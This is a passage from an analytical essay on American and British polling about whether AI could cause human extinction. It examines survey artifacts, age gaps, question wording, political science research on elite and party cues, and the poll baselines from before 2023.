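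Bogus young respondents could explain some of the online result, but probably not all of it. Suppose that sincere young people were no more concerned than the over-65s, at 30%, and that every bogus respondent claiming to be young clicked "concerned". If bogus respondents made up 12% of the group, as the submarine question suggests, measured concern would be 0.88 × 30 + 12, or about 38%. The Holocaust result implies a share nearer 18%, which would give 42%. The same December poll also found 48% of young adults opposed to legal abortion, compared with 23% in a Pew Research Center survey. Almost a third of the young respondents would have to be bogus to explain that gap. Even that share would raise concern to only 53%, and reaching 60% would require 43% of them to be bogus.

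Careless answers could explain between a quarter and three-quarters of the age gap, under assumptions chosen to make that share as large as possible. Other evidence suggests that part of the gap was real. Younger people were also more likely to think AI might cause extinction in Rethink Priorities' survey, which used a different panel and attention checks. YouGov also found no age difference in concern about nuclear weapons or world war, although respondents who habitually click "yes" should have raised the younger group's figures on those questions too.

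However, the age gap was about as wide for asteroids, alien invasion and acts of God as it was for AI. It appeared even before any cause was mentioned, when 62% of the young and 29% of the old were concerned about the end of the human race. The reason younger respondents answered this way had little to do with AI in particular.

The telephone result has weaknesses too. Monmouth interviewed a probability sample, but it included only 805 people and had a margin of error of 5.7 points. The difference between the oldest and youngest groups was 15 points, barely more than its margin of error of about 14. The interviews also took place before GPT-4 and the pause letter, and the question was whether AI "could eventually pose a threat" to the human race, which is milder than causing its end.

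Online polls may miss worried older people for another reason, which is that a 75-year-old who takes internet surveys for money is probably more comfortable with computers than most people that age. Rethink Priorities found that its respondents who seldom used the internet were, if anything, more concerned about AI, and it could not reach people who never go online. An online panel could therefore show too little concern among older people while bogus respondents inflated it among the young. Both errors would push the age pattern away from Monmouth's.

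The age pattern also changes with the question, even when the pollster and the panel stay the same. Young respondents thought extinction likelier than older ones did in April, but in June Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement with the CAIS statement among 18-to-24-year-olds, although a majority of them still agreed. A possible reason appears in the written explanations, where 43.3% of the younger objectors said that other problems mattered more, compared with 27.8% of the older ones. A young person can believe that AI might kill everyone and still think that climate change is the more immediate threat.

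Later telephone polling has not clearly shown which age group is more worried. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found 80% of Americans concerned about AI in general, with high levels in every age group. The 2023 polls do not firmly show whether the young or the old were more afraid, so age does not help explain what worried people that year. Clearly greater fear among the young might have pointed to the chatbots as the cause, and clearly greater fear among the old to the news.

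### What held up across the wordings

Pollsters can defend these results on the grounds that the pattern of concern persisted through considerable rewording. YouGov's 46% held up despite a change of question order, an "impossible" option and eight competing causes, and YouGov reports that another firm, Conjointly, got similar results with the same question. A majority supported the CAIS statement in all three polls that tested it. Support for a pause also stayed well ahead of opposition however pollsters phrased the question.

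The answers also formed a sensible pattern, which suggests that the polls recorded more than non-attitudes. Respondents put nuclear weapons 41 points above aliens and found extinction more likely over 50 years than over 10, which people choosing at random would not do. Nuclear war and climate change ranked ahead of AI when respondents rated each danger, when they had to pick one, and when British respondents wrote their own lists.

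Agreement among the polls is good evidence against the claim that one loaded question created the concern, but it doesn't show that any particular percentage is right. Online polls can also agree while sharing the same faults. Of the 112 AI opinion studies whose sampling methods Dreksler and colleagues could compare, 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments. The best evidence from outside the opt-in panels is still the pair of telephone polls from the first half of 2023. They make it likely that about half the public would express concern if asked, but they don't show whether the true figure for YouGov's exact question was 40% or 50%.

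Wording still matters as much in 2026. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which is about as weak a claim about extinction as a pollster can make. When YouGov asked about the stronger claim that AI would cause the end of humanity, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, according to *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), also from September, reported another poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

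The phrase "threaten human survival" also doesn't specify whether the threat comes from people using AI or from AI itself. In the September telephone poll, Quinnipiac University found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Broader questions don't reliably produce higher figures, either. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, even though that category includes AI, which had worried 46% three years earlier.

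The recent polls show more clearly how important voters consider AI. In the June 2026 survey that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but left AI out of their two most important issues. The remaining 2% or so, roughly one in thirteen of those who expected extinction, put AI in their top two. In all, 6% of voters put AI in their top two, so most of them must have had something other than extinction in mind.

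Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. The evidence concerns jobs. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has gone furthest. People get no such early experience of extinction, so what they hear from others may affect their opinions more.

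## What does political science say about how publics follow elites?

Most people will give a pollster an opinion on a foreign war, a currency dispute or a budget deficit, though few have direct experience of any of them. Political scientists usually argue that people pick up such opinions from politicians, experts and the press. The evidence for this is strong where people follow political parties and patchier elsewhere. The 2023 warnings about AI came mostly from scientists and company heads, so the patchier evidence is more relevant to them.

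### From message to survey answer

The most influential account comes from the political scientist John Zaller. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), he argued that people rarely have fixed attitudes on specific issues, so they answer a pollster's questions from whatever ideas come to mind most easily. He used the term "considerations" for ideas that might incline a person to one side. A voter asked about a trade agreement might think of a closed factory, a cheap television or a senator's speech, and the answer depends on which comes to mind that day.

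Zaller named his model Receive-Accept-Sample (RAS), after what people do with political messages. People receive a message when they come across it and understand it. Those with more political awareness, Zaller's term for how closely people follow politics, receive more messages. People then accept or resist each message they receive. They tend to resist arguments that conflict with their predispositions, which are stable leanings such as party loyalty or religious values. But according to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a university handout, they resist only if they know enough to see the conflict. A Republican who doesn't realise that a proposal comes from Democrats has no party reason to reject it.

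When people accept a message, it becomes a consideration. When asked a question, they sample from their considerations, and recent ones come to mind faster. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the answer as an average of the considerations that come to mind. A question that mentions Elon Musk, as Morning Consult's did in April 2023, gives every respondent a new consideration just before they answer. Someone who has never received a message on the subject has nothing to average and may give a non-attitude.

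The model works only if predispositions are separate from the messages they filter. If elites also shaped predispositions, it would be hard to tell resistance to a message from the effects of earlier persuasion. According to a summary of the book by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Zaller thought elites had little effect on predispositions in the short run but probably some over the long run. Treating the two as separate is therefore reasonable over a few months of news, but much less so over a lifetime.

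### A worked example

The central claim fits in one line:

P(opinion change) = P(receiving the message) × P(accepting it, once received).

Politically aware people are more likely to receive a message but less likely to accept an unwelcome one. For example, if a president campaigns for an arms treaty, voters from the other party who start out against it are more likely to hear the president's case if they are politically aware, but less likely to be persuaded by it.

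| Political awareness | Chance of receiving the message | Chance of accepting it, once received | Chance of opinion change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Middle | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| High | 90% | 20% | 18% |

Moderately aware voters change their opinions most. The least aware voters would have been easy to persuade, but nine in ten never heard the message. Nearly all of the most aware voters heard it, but most of them recognised it as the other side's argument. In general, opinion change peaks at the level of awareness where a slight increase would raise the chance of hearing a message and lower the chance of accepting it by the same proportion.

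If a less intense campaign reaches only 5% of the least aware, 15% of the middle group and 60% of the most aware, the chances of change become 4%, 9% and 12%. The most aware are now the most likely to change, because few of the others receive the message. A researcher looking for the effects of a message therefore needs to know how intense the campaign was.

### When elites agree and when they divide

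If leaders of both parties support the treaty, a well-informed voter has no party reason to reject it. Acceptance stays at, say, 80% for everyone, and the chances of a change in opinion become 8%, 40% and 72% for people who pay low, medium and high attention to politics. Attentive Democrats and Republicans move together, while inattentive people in both parties stay roughly where they were.

*Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller 1991) extended the model to cases where the parties send opposing messages. Suppose that people at each level of awareness receive both parties' messages equally often and accept 80% of those from their own party. The inattentive also accept 80% of the other party's messages because they don't notice who is speaking, while the middle group accepts 50% and the most attentive accept 10%.

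| Political awareness | Receives each message | Accepts own party's message | Accepts other party's message | Share of accepted messages from own party | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 0 points |
| Middle | 50% | 80% | 50% | 62% | 23 points |
| High | 90% | 80% | 10% | 89% | 78 points |

A highly aware person has a 72% chance of taking in their own party's message (0.9 × 0.8) and a 9% chance of taking in the opposing one (0.9 × 0.1). On average, then, 89% (72 ÷ 81) of the messages they have stored favour their own party. For highly aware members of the other party, only 11% of stored messages favour that first party, which gives the 78-point gap. When the two groups sample from their stored messages to answer a survey, they will give very different answers even though they watched the same news.

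Zaller's best evidence came from the Vietnam War. In August 1964 the Senate voted 88 to 2 to authorise military force, so Americans were hearing much the same message from both parties. An antiwar message then emerged, faintly at first. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) reports that between 1964 and 1966 moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. This split makes sense if the louder pro-war message was reaching both groups and the quieter antiwar one was reaching only the highly informed. It is hard to explain if liberals were simply thinking the war through for themselves.

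Zaller's later examples are weaker evidence but suggest how far the pattern extends. Among the best-informed quarter of voters in a 2008 survey, 89% of those who wanted to stay in Iraq opposed government action on global warming, while 63% of those who wanted to pull out favoured it. No obvious reasoning connects the two issues. In 2007, when George W. Bush was running a budget deficit, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit a very important problem. By 2011, when Barack Obama was running one, Republicans were more likely to do so. Both times, the gap was widest among the well informed.

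### Tests of who follows whom

When voters agree with the politicians they support, they may have adopted the politicians' views or chosen politicians who shared theirs. Panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly, can help separate the two. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Lenz used them to compare voters' views before and after an issue became prominent. In the 2000 presidential campaign, for instance, Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. By the end of the campaign, voters' views on the plan matched their choice of candidate more closely. Lenz found that this was mainly because voters had adopted the position of the candidate they already preferred.

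The same voters gave these opinions they had taken from elites little weight when they voted. According to *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a report on the book, Lenz found that people judged presidential candidates by performance even when they disagreed with them on policy. Zaller sums this up by saying that partisans "parrot the party line, but do not vote it". He also notes that the finding rests on a few cases over short periods. If it holds more widely, a poll can detect a real effect of elite cues that has almost no political consequences.

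Panel surveys cannot show whether voters adopted a leader's position because of the leader or because of the arguments that came with it. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler (2017) separated the two with the help of eight Democratic legislators from one Midwestern state. They surveyed constituents by phone and dropped those who already agreed with their legislator on all four chosen issues. They then randomly chose who would get an official letter in which the legislator took a position the constituent had not shared. A week after the letters arrived, they asked for people's views again in a survey that appeared to be unrelated.

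In the first experiment, one legislator sent a letter to some of 1,146 constituents, 395 of whom answered the second survey. Those assigned a letter were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him. Just over half of them remembered getting mail from him that year, compared with 20% of the others. If the letter affected only the extra 30% or so who noticed it, it must have persuaded about 22% of them, since 0.30 × 0.22 is roughly 0.065. This calculation applies the RAS multiplication to a real mailing, though memory is a rough measure of who reads their mail.

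The second experiment, with seven more legislators, varied how much justification the letters gave. Some constituents got a letter with no political position, some got a position with a sentence or two of bland justification, and others got the same position with several paragraphs of reasons. On a scale from 0 (disagree) to 1 (agree), the bland letter moved opinion by 0.039 and the fuller one by 0.022. Only the bland letter's effect was statistically significant, but the two effects did not differ significantly from each other. The extra arguments did not visibly help. Constituents also did not think less of legislators for taking positions that the constituents had opposed.

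These effects are small, and each came from a single letter. Only 33% and 41% of those first surveyed completed the second survey. But the recipients did not know they were in an experiment, and the letters came from real politicians about real disputes, such as the minimum wage and drivers' licences for undocumented immigrants. Most other experiments in this field have neither advantage.

Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, compared loyalty to a party with loyalty to its ideas, using issues on which Donald Trump had at various times endorsed both liberal and conservative policies. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and self-described conservatives were among those most likely to follow him whether the policy was liberal or conservative, although a Republican who cared mainly about conservative principles should have resisted the liberal ones.

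People who knew little about politics were also more likely to follow Trump. This is consistent with Zaller's RAS model, even though the best-informed partisans in that model follow their leaders most closely. When an experimenter shows every respondent Trump's position, the chance of receiving the message is about 100%, so the result depends on the chance of accepting it. Under the RAS model, uninformed people accept messages more readily. Outside an experiment, many of them would never have heard what Trump thought.

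War is a harder test because its costs are visible. Adam Berinsky's *In Time of War* (2009) found that partisan cues influenced American support for wars, from the Second World War to Iraq, more than casualties did. In a 2006 experiment on a hypothetical intervention in South Korea, telling people about casualties had no statistically significant effect on their support, while telling them where the parties stood did. But Democrats did not become more supportive when told that Democratic leaders were in favour, presumably because the Iraq War was going badly and many had already made up their minds about military intervention.

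### When experts can move opinion without a party

Most of this research concerns politicians. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, come closer to the situation in early 2023 because they also tested the effect of experts' views. They ran nine experiments on about 2,000 Americans in a 2012 YouGov online survey. Everyone read a short description of an international issue. One group read nothing more. The other groups also read the same view from many experts, whom the text described as Democrats, as Republicans or with no party.

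| Issue and expert view | Respondents | Agreement with no cue | Change: experts with no party | Change: Democratic experts | Change: Republican experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't retaliate over China's currency | Democrats | 13% | +23 | +16 | +12 |
| | Republicans | 8% | +16 | +18 | +20 |
| Use the World Trade Organization's dispute process more | Democrats | 19% | +16 | +20 | +4 |
| | Republicans | 13% | +23 | +23 | +34 |
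| Limit emissions with "cap and trade" | Democrats | 58% | +1 | 0 | −11 |
| | Republicans | 18% | 0 | 0 | +11 |

Changes in the table are in percentage points, and those of four points or fewer could easily be due to chance. On China's currency, where few people in either party agreed with the experts at first, it hardly mattered who the experts were, and even those from the opposing party moved opinion. On cap and trade, a system of tradable pollution permits, the parties were already about 40 points apart, and experts without a party label had no effect. An endorsement from Republican experts won over some Republicans but drove away as many Democrats, even though most Democrats had supported the policy to begin with.

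Guisinger and Saunders conclude that information can change opinion on issues that have not divided the parties, and that on divided issues people respond mainly to party labels. Experts shifted Democrats' answers about the WTO's dispute process even though three-quarters of Democrats had no opinion about it. The main exception was military intervention in Syria, which few people in either party supported. Experts barely moved opinion on it in 2012 and did not move it at all when the researchers repeated the test during the chemical weapons crisis of August 2013. The researchers suspect this was because people were weary after Iraq and Afghanistan. So even when an issue does not divide the parties, people may not follow experts if experience has already led them to a different view.

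The result also has limits as a guide to public debate. Respondents read one confident, unchallenged message and answered immediately. The researchers also classified issues as divided or undivided using the answers of people who saw no expert view, which is sensible but doesn't explain how the issues came to be that way.

Research from the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that experts can sometimes influence the public even when politics is bitter. *Endorsements vs. information* tested messages about vaccines and masks in collaboration with health authorities. It found that guidance from experts often helped and rarely polarised people, whereas endorsements from partisan figures often lowered people's intention to get vaccinated. People may treat advice about their own health differently from an opinion about carbon permits, which could explain why experts did better here than on cap and trade.

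### Where cue-taking runs out

Many experiments give people a party cue and almost nothing else to go on, which makes cues look stronger than they are. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock gave people a substantial description of a policy as well as the parties' positions on it. The content of the policy affected their opinions at least as much as the party cues did, though Bullock stressed that people seldom have much information. Two large experiments described in the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* later led researchers to argue, similarly, that knowledge can move voters beyond automatic loyalty to a party.

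Loyalty to a party leader might still make people less receptive to opposing arguments. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested this in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), using 24 issues and 48 persuasive messages. Trump and Biden voters saw their leader's position, a message arguing against it, both or neither. If loyalty had this effect, the message should have been less persuasive to voters who also saw their leader's position.

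Reminding partisans that their leader disagreed with an argument did little to weaken its effect. In one example from MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), Trump voters who read that waterboarding rarely produces reliable intelligence moved towards that view by a similar amount whether or not the researchers had reminded them that Trump approved of waterboarding. Leaders' cues also moved opinion, so people seem to have treated the cue and the argument as separate pieces of information and added them up. The study had more than 5,000 participants, and Brailey and Kelly got the same results from its data in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*. However, participants saw the leaders' cues without the talking points from friendly media that usually accompany them.

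This fits poorly with the strict RAS account, in which well-informed people spot and reject unwelcome messages, but better with the broader claim that elites shape opinion by deciding which messages people hear. If most people will give some weight to any reasonable argument, the people who choose which arguments get on television have considerable influence.

People also take cues from one another. In five survey experiments, Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff found that cues from ordinary people were at least as strong as those from political elites (*A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy*, 2017). *Elite Cues or Social Cues?*, published by Harvard's Epicenter, describes one of these experiments, which asked whether the United States should comply with an obscure international tribunal. People's support for compliance rose when they heard that other respondents supported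 it and fell when they heard that others opposed it. The effects of cues from party elites varied widely by issue. News reports about polls also contain social cues, since readers who see that 61% of Americans believe AI threatens humanity learn what their peers think.

Party cues may matter less outside experiments than laboratory results suggest. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte 2025) used party cues as they appear in actual news reports and found that most people barely changed their policy views. *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* (Tappin and Hewitt) also found that the effects fade. It showed people party cues on five issues, and about half the original effect remained three days later. The effect was therefore more than a passing reaction to the wording of a question, but it faded too quickly to expect a single cue in May to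 still influence answers in July unless someone repeated it.

Views on abortion are among the opinions that hardly change. They are about as stable as party loyalty, according to work by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels that Zaller discusses. Between 1982 and 1997, the correlation between people's party and their view of abortion rose from 0.07 to 0.22, and from 0.04 to 0.36 among the best informed. Some of that rise came from people adopting their party's view, but women and well-informed men were more likely to change party than to change their view of abortion.

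Influence can also run from the public to elites. President Kennedy privately expected to fail in Vietnam but told a journalist that he could not give it up to the communists and still win re-election. Polls at the time did not show such strong public commitment to Vietnam. Zaller, following the political scientist V. O. Key, calls this latent opinion, meaning views that polls may miss but that politicians expect voters to hold by the next election. If leaders choose their message partly by guessing what the public will want, later agreement between them and the public makes their influence look larger than it was. This could also apply to AI risk, since the Center for AI Safety presented its 2023 statement as being in line with public sentiment.

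### What the news puts on people's minds

News coverage can affect which issues people think are important, even when it doesn't favor a side. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw called this effect agenda-setting in its founding study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and measured how much attention the local and national media gave to each. The voters' and the media's rankings of the issues were almost identical, with a correlation above 0.96.

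A correlation from one town could mean that editors were following their readers. To rule that out, Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder controlled the news in experiments collected in *News That Matters* (1987). Residents of New Haven, Connecticut, watched what they believed was the previous evening's broadcast on several successive days, but the researchers had added stories to some versions. Viewers who saw reports about weak American defences ranked defence second among eight national problems, up from sixth before the experiment. They also gave the president's handling of defence more weight when judging his overall performance.

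Agenda-setting fits the RAS model easily, since people more readily recall considerations from recent news. But agenda-setting concerns salience, which can rise without any change in what people think of the issue.

Framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations weigh more than others. It is a middle case between agenda-setting and outright persuasion. Some reports treat AI mainly as a threat to jobs and others treat it mainly as a threat to survival. Both kinds could make readers equally interested in AI but leave them worried about different things.

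### What happened with climate change

Climate change is the closest precedent for scientists warning the public about a global danger that most people cannot observe for themselves. In the late 1990s, nearly equal shares of Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright found that the gap between the parties had passed 30 points by 2008, even though the scientific evidence had grown stronger. If people had taken their cues mainly from scientists, the parties should have moved together.

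*Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), by Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins, combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of American concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010 and compared its movements with those of several possible influences. Politicians' statements and votes had some of the largest effects, along with the state of the economy. Concern tended to be higher when Democrats in Congress made more statements about the issue, and lower when more Republicans voted against environmental measures. News coverage also had an effect, but it largely followed the politicians and the economy. Extreme weather had no detectable effect on national opinion, and efforts to spread scientific information had very little.

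The study covers nine years, or 36 quarters, which is not much data for separating half a dozen influences that also affect one another. Politicians may also have spoken up when they sensed that the public was ready to listen. The study begins in 2002, by which time many people had been hearing about climate change for over a decade, so scientists could have done most of their persuading before then.

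To find out what the public had heard about climate change, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula analysed more than 8,000 news stories for *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018). As the issue gained political importance, politicians appeared in the coverage more often, and Democrats more often than Republicans. Organised climate sceptics, whom many accounts blame for the partisan division, received relatively little coverage. Merkley and Stecula argue that many Republicans became sceptical because they kept hearing about the issue from Democrats. Democrats in Guisinger and Saunders' experiment similarly turned against cap and trade, which had started as a Republican idea, when Republican experts endorsed it.

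Research on other scientific disputes fits this pattern. According to *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research*, when party leaders openly disagree, party differences tend to be greater among people with a college education than among those without. Education helps people recognise their own party's cues, so it does not protect them from party influence.

Looking back on his book in 2012, Zaller wrote that opinion might still form from the top down, but that "science-minded elites are not the top". The book had given scientists a larger role, imagining a country called Purple Land where expert communities worked out good policies and politicians passed them on to the public. By 2012 he thought that activists, interest groups and politicians did most to start new party disputes.

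### A technical issue without party positions

Scientists should have their best chance of leading opinion before the parties take sides. When warnings come from researchers and companies, the theory implies that people who follow the news should become more concerned, Democrats and Republicans alike, while people who pay little attention should hardly change. If inattentive people are just as concerned as everyone else, their concern probably came from something other than recent warnings, unless those warnings reached almost everyone.

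Guisinger and Saunders' results suggest roughly how large the change might be. On the four issues where the fewest people initially shared the experts' view, experts without a party label raised agreement by an average of about 16 points across the two parties. About 84% of people had not agreed initially, so the experts persuaded roughly one in five of them. On an issue where half the public already agreed, the same rate would add about 10 points, or 5 if only half the public noticed the warning. A single warning might therefore move a national poll by less than the typical error of an opt-in panel, and part of that change would fade within days, though several months of warnings could have a considerably larger effect.

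Open disagreement among experts should weaken elites' influence on public opinion. When one famous scientist warns of catastrophe and another dismisses it, attentive people hear both, and without party labels they can't quickly tell which one is on their side. Some will rely on other predispositions, such as trust in scientists or dislike of large technology companies. A warning from a company head is particularly ambiguous because listeners can take it as an admission that the product is dangerous or as advertising for how powerful it is.

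Party cues can also have small effects on opinions about unfamiliar technologies. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, a 2025 experiment, tested messages about cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. When the message came from their own party, the share of Democrats who wanted both this technology and emissions cuts rose from 62% to 65%. Republicans' policy preferences barely changed. Perhaps both groups relied on their existing views about climate change, and people who had never seen a news report about dangerous AI could similarly rely on older ideas about machines.

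If party leaders adopt opposing positions, the RAS model implies that the division will appear first among people who follow politics most closely. Until party leaders divide, party cues would not easily explain a large party gap.

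## Was the public already concerned before 2023?

If older stories about machines had already made many people uneasy, polls from before the chatbots should show it. Pollsters rarely asked about human extinction in those years and almost never repeated a question, but Monmouth University asked about it by telephone in 2015 and repeated the question in January 2023.

### Two telephone polls, eight years apart

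Monmouth University's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) surveyed 1,005 adults by phone between 30 March and 2 April 2015. It found that 44% were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". When Monmouth asked again on 26–30 January 2023, 55% were. Most of the increase was in the share who were very worried, which rose from 16% to 25%. The share not at all worried fell from 27% to 16%.

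ChatGPT had been public for two months by the time of the second poll, and 60% of respondents had heard of products like it. The pause letter came two months after that poll and the CAIS statement four months after it, so neither can have contributed to the rise.

Some of the difference could be luck. The margin of error on the difference between two separate polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Monmouth printed a margin of 3.1 points for 2015 and 5.7 for 2023:

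√(3.1² + 5.7²) ≈ 6.5 points.

However, only the 2023 margin allows for the extra uncertainty that comes from weighting and sample design. A simple random sample of 805 people, the size of the 2023 poll, would have a margin of 3.5 points, so the allowance multiplied the margin by about 1.65. Doing the same to the 2015 margin raises it to 5.1, and the combined figure becomes

√(5.1² + 5.7²) ≈ 7.7 points.

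The 11-point rise exceeds both margins, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Using the larger margin, the true rise could have been anywhere from 3 to 19 points. The share of respondents who answered on a landline also fell, from 70% in 2015 to 35% in 2023. Monmouth weighted both polls by age, education and other characteristics, which should remove most, but perhaps not all, of the effect of that change.

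| Answer | 1987 | April 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about a threat to the human race's existence | – | 44% | 55% |
| AI would do more harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| AI would do equal amounts of harm and good | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| AI would do more good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | – | 72% | 73% |
| Thinking machines would hurt quality of life | – | 54% | 56% |

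Answers to Monmouth's other questions about harm hardly changed. Americans may have come to fear for the species without becoming gloomier about jobs or daily life, or the order of the questions may have affected their answers. The questions on overall harm, jobs and quality of life came early in the AI section, in the same order both years. The question about the human race came at the end, and by 2023 Monmouth had put several new questions ahead of it, on topics including ChatGPT, news articles written by AI and students who cheat. The last of these, immediately before it, was whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Someone who has just considered whether AI needs a regulator may be more willing to call it dangerous.

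Question order probably explains only part of the 11-point rise, if any. Eleven points would be a large effect for question order. When YouGov rearranged its own questionnaire in April 2023, concern stayed at 46%. Monmouth's respondents also judged robotic nurses and nuclear plant monitoring much as they had in 2015, even though they had just answered the questions about ChatGPT.

The polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans the question about overall harm in 1987. About two in five expected AI to do more harm than good, and about two in five still did in 2015 and 2023. The share expecting more good than harm fell by almost half between 1987 and 2015, while many more people expected equal harm and good. Pessimism about AI is therefore much older than chatbots, although people who expected more harm than good in 1987 may have been thinking of factory jobs.

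### Americans between 2015 and 2023

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov in June 2018. They asked respondents to imagine "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do almost every economically relevant task better than a typical person, and to predict its long-run effect on humanity. Twelve percent said it would be "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Another 22% expected it to be bad on balance, 26% expected it to be good or extremely good, and 18% didn't know.

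The 2018 figure of 12% is much lower than Monmouth's 44%, but the criterion for being counted was stricter. Someone who expects AI to turn out well can still worry that it "could eventually" threaten the human race, and would be in Monmouth's figure but not in the 12%. Monmouth's interviewers also recorded "don't know" only when people volunteered it, which 1% did. The 12% is probably closer to the share of people who expected disaster, and Monmouth's 44% to the share who found the idea disturbing.

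People also did not think such machines were far off. The median respondent gave them a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. Yet when Zhang and Dafoe asked each respondent to rate five of 15 global risks over the next ten years, respondents rated harm from AI among the least likely and least severe. Its ratings were close to those for harm from synthetic biology and well below those for weapons of mass destruction. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people either did not see AI as a major global risk or expected the worst harm to be more than ten years away.

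In another part of the survey, respondents rated the importance of problems that governments and technology companies might need to manage, including an accident with a critical AI system that killed at least a tenth of humanity. They rated such an accident as less important than data privacy or fake content online, presumably because they thought it unlikely. Many Americans in 2018 could evidently imagine a catastrophe from AI, but they did not see preventing one as urgent.

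A poll the following year found more alarm. Scott Rasmussen and the firm HarrisX surveyed 1,004 registered voters on 17–18 April 2019, and 57% considered AI a threat to the human race, as Palmer (2019) reported for the *Daily Mail*. The survey took place more than three years before ChatGPT's release, yet its figure is slightly above Monmouth's for January 2023. The two polls differ in wording and sample, so the result cannot show when concern rose. But it makes it harder to assume that the rise over the eight years happened in the last two months, after ChatGPT's release.

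Polls seem to have differed on whether younger or older people were more worried about AI even before the chatbots. In an early online poll of Americans, 38% of under-30s thought AI would put human life at risk, compared with 17% of over-65s, according to YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead...*. Monmouth's 2015 interviews leaned the other way, with 42% of under-35s worried and 49% of people aged 55 and over. Online and telephone polls differed in the same way in 2023.

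### What British polls add

In a March 2016 YouGov survey for the British Science Association, 36% of Britons thought that AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, according to Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016). More people worried about jobs, and Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports that 60% expected AI and robots to reduce the number of jobs within ten years.

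A higher British figure from 2017 is almost useless as a baseline. International Business Times' *Rise of the Terminator?* reported that 62% of 2,000 adults surveyed by the company SQS thought killer robots were likely or very likely to become real. SQS first reminded respondents that films and television series portray intelligent robots that malfunction and kill humans, then asked how far away that technology was, not whether it would threaten everyone.

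YouGov's British polling series is more useful. Since 2016, the company has asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and has separately asked whether the government should have contingency plans for each threat. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence...* (2023) gives the trend.

| British wave | Chose robots or AI as a likely cause of extinction | Wanted government plans for robots or AI |
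|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 5% | 27% |
| January 2022 | 7% | 43% |
| Mid-2023, soon after the CAIS statement | 17% | 64% |

YouGov asked once more in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The share choosing nuclear war rose 18 points to 61%. YouGov found the other causes effectively unchanged, so AI must have stayed near 7%.

The detailed results from YouGov (2022), covering 1,747 adults, suggest that the limit of three choices was not the main reason for AI's low share. The limit might have had some effect, since a worried person could use all three choices on war, climate change and disease. But the percentages for all the causes add up to 203, so the average respondent chose only about two, and many people who left AI out could still have added it. In that wave AI tied with solar flares and came well behind the death of the world's bees, at 16%.

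Support for contingency plans rose earlier. Between 2016 and January 2022, the share of Britons who wanted plans for AI rose by 16 points, the biggest change YouGov found for any threat. Support for climate plans rose by six points over the same period and support for nuclear plans by three, so a general enthusiasm for planning after COVID-19 cannot fully explain the change. Over two-fifths of the eventual 37-point rise had happened by then. Britons had become more willing to treat AI as a serious threat, but hardly any more of them thought it was one of the most likely causes of human extinction.

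YouGov has continued to ask the question. *Likelihood of various human extinction events* (Field, 2025) lists a January 2025 survey of 2,225 adults in Britain but doesn't give their answers. In the United States, 16% chose AI in August 2025 (YouGov, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) and 12% in September (YouGov, *The Rapture*, 2025), when the question followed ten others about God, the Bible and the end of the world. The four-point gap is close to the limit of what chance would produce. The August figure is close to Britain's 17%, and the September figure is midway between that and Britain's earlier 7%, but without an American figure from before 2023, they can't show a rise in American concern.

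### Films, news and conversation

Science fiction is the obvious possible source of public concern about AI before the chatbots. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 kills astronauts, and in the *Terminator* films, the defence system Skynet tries to exterminate humanity.

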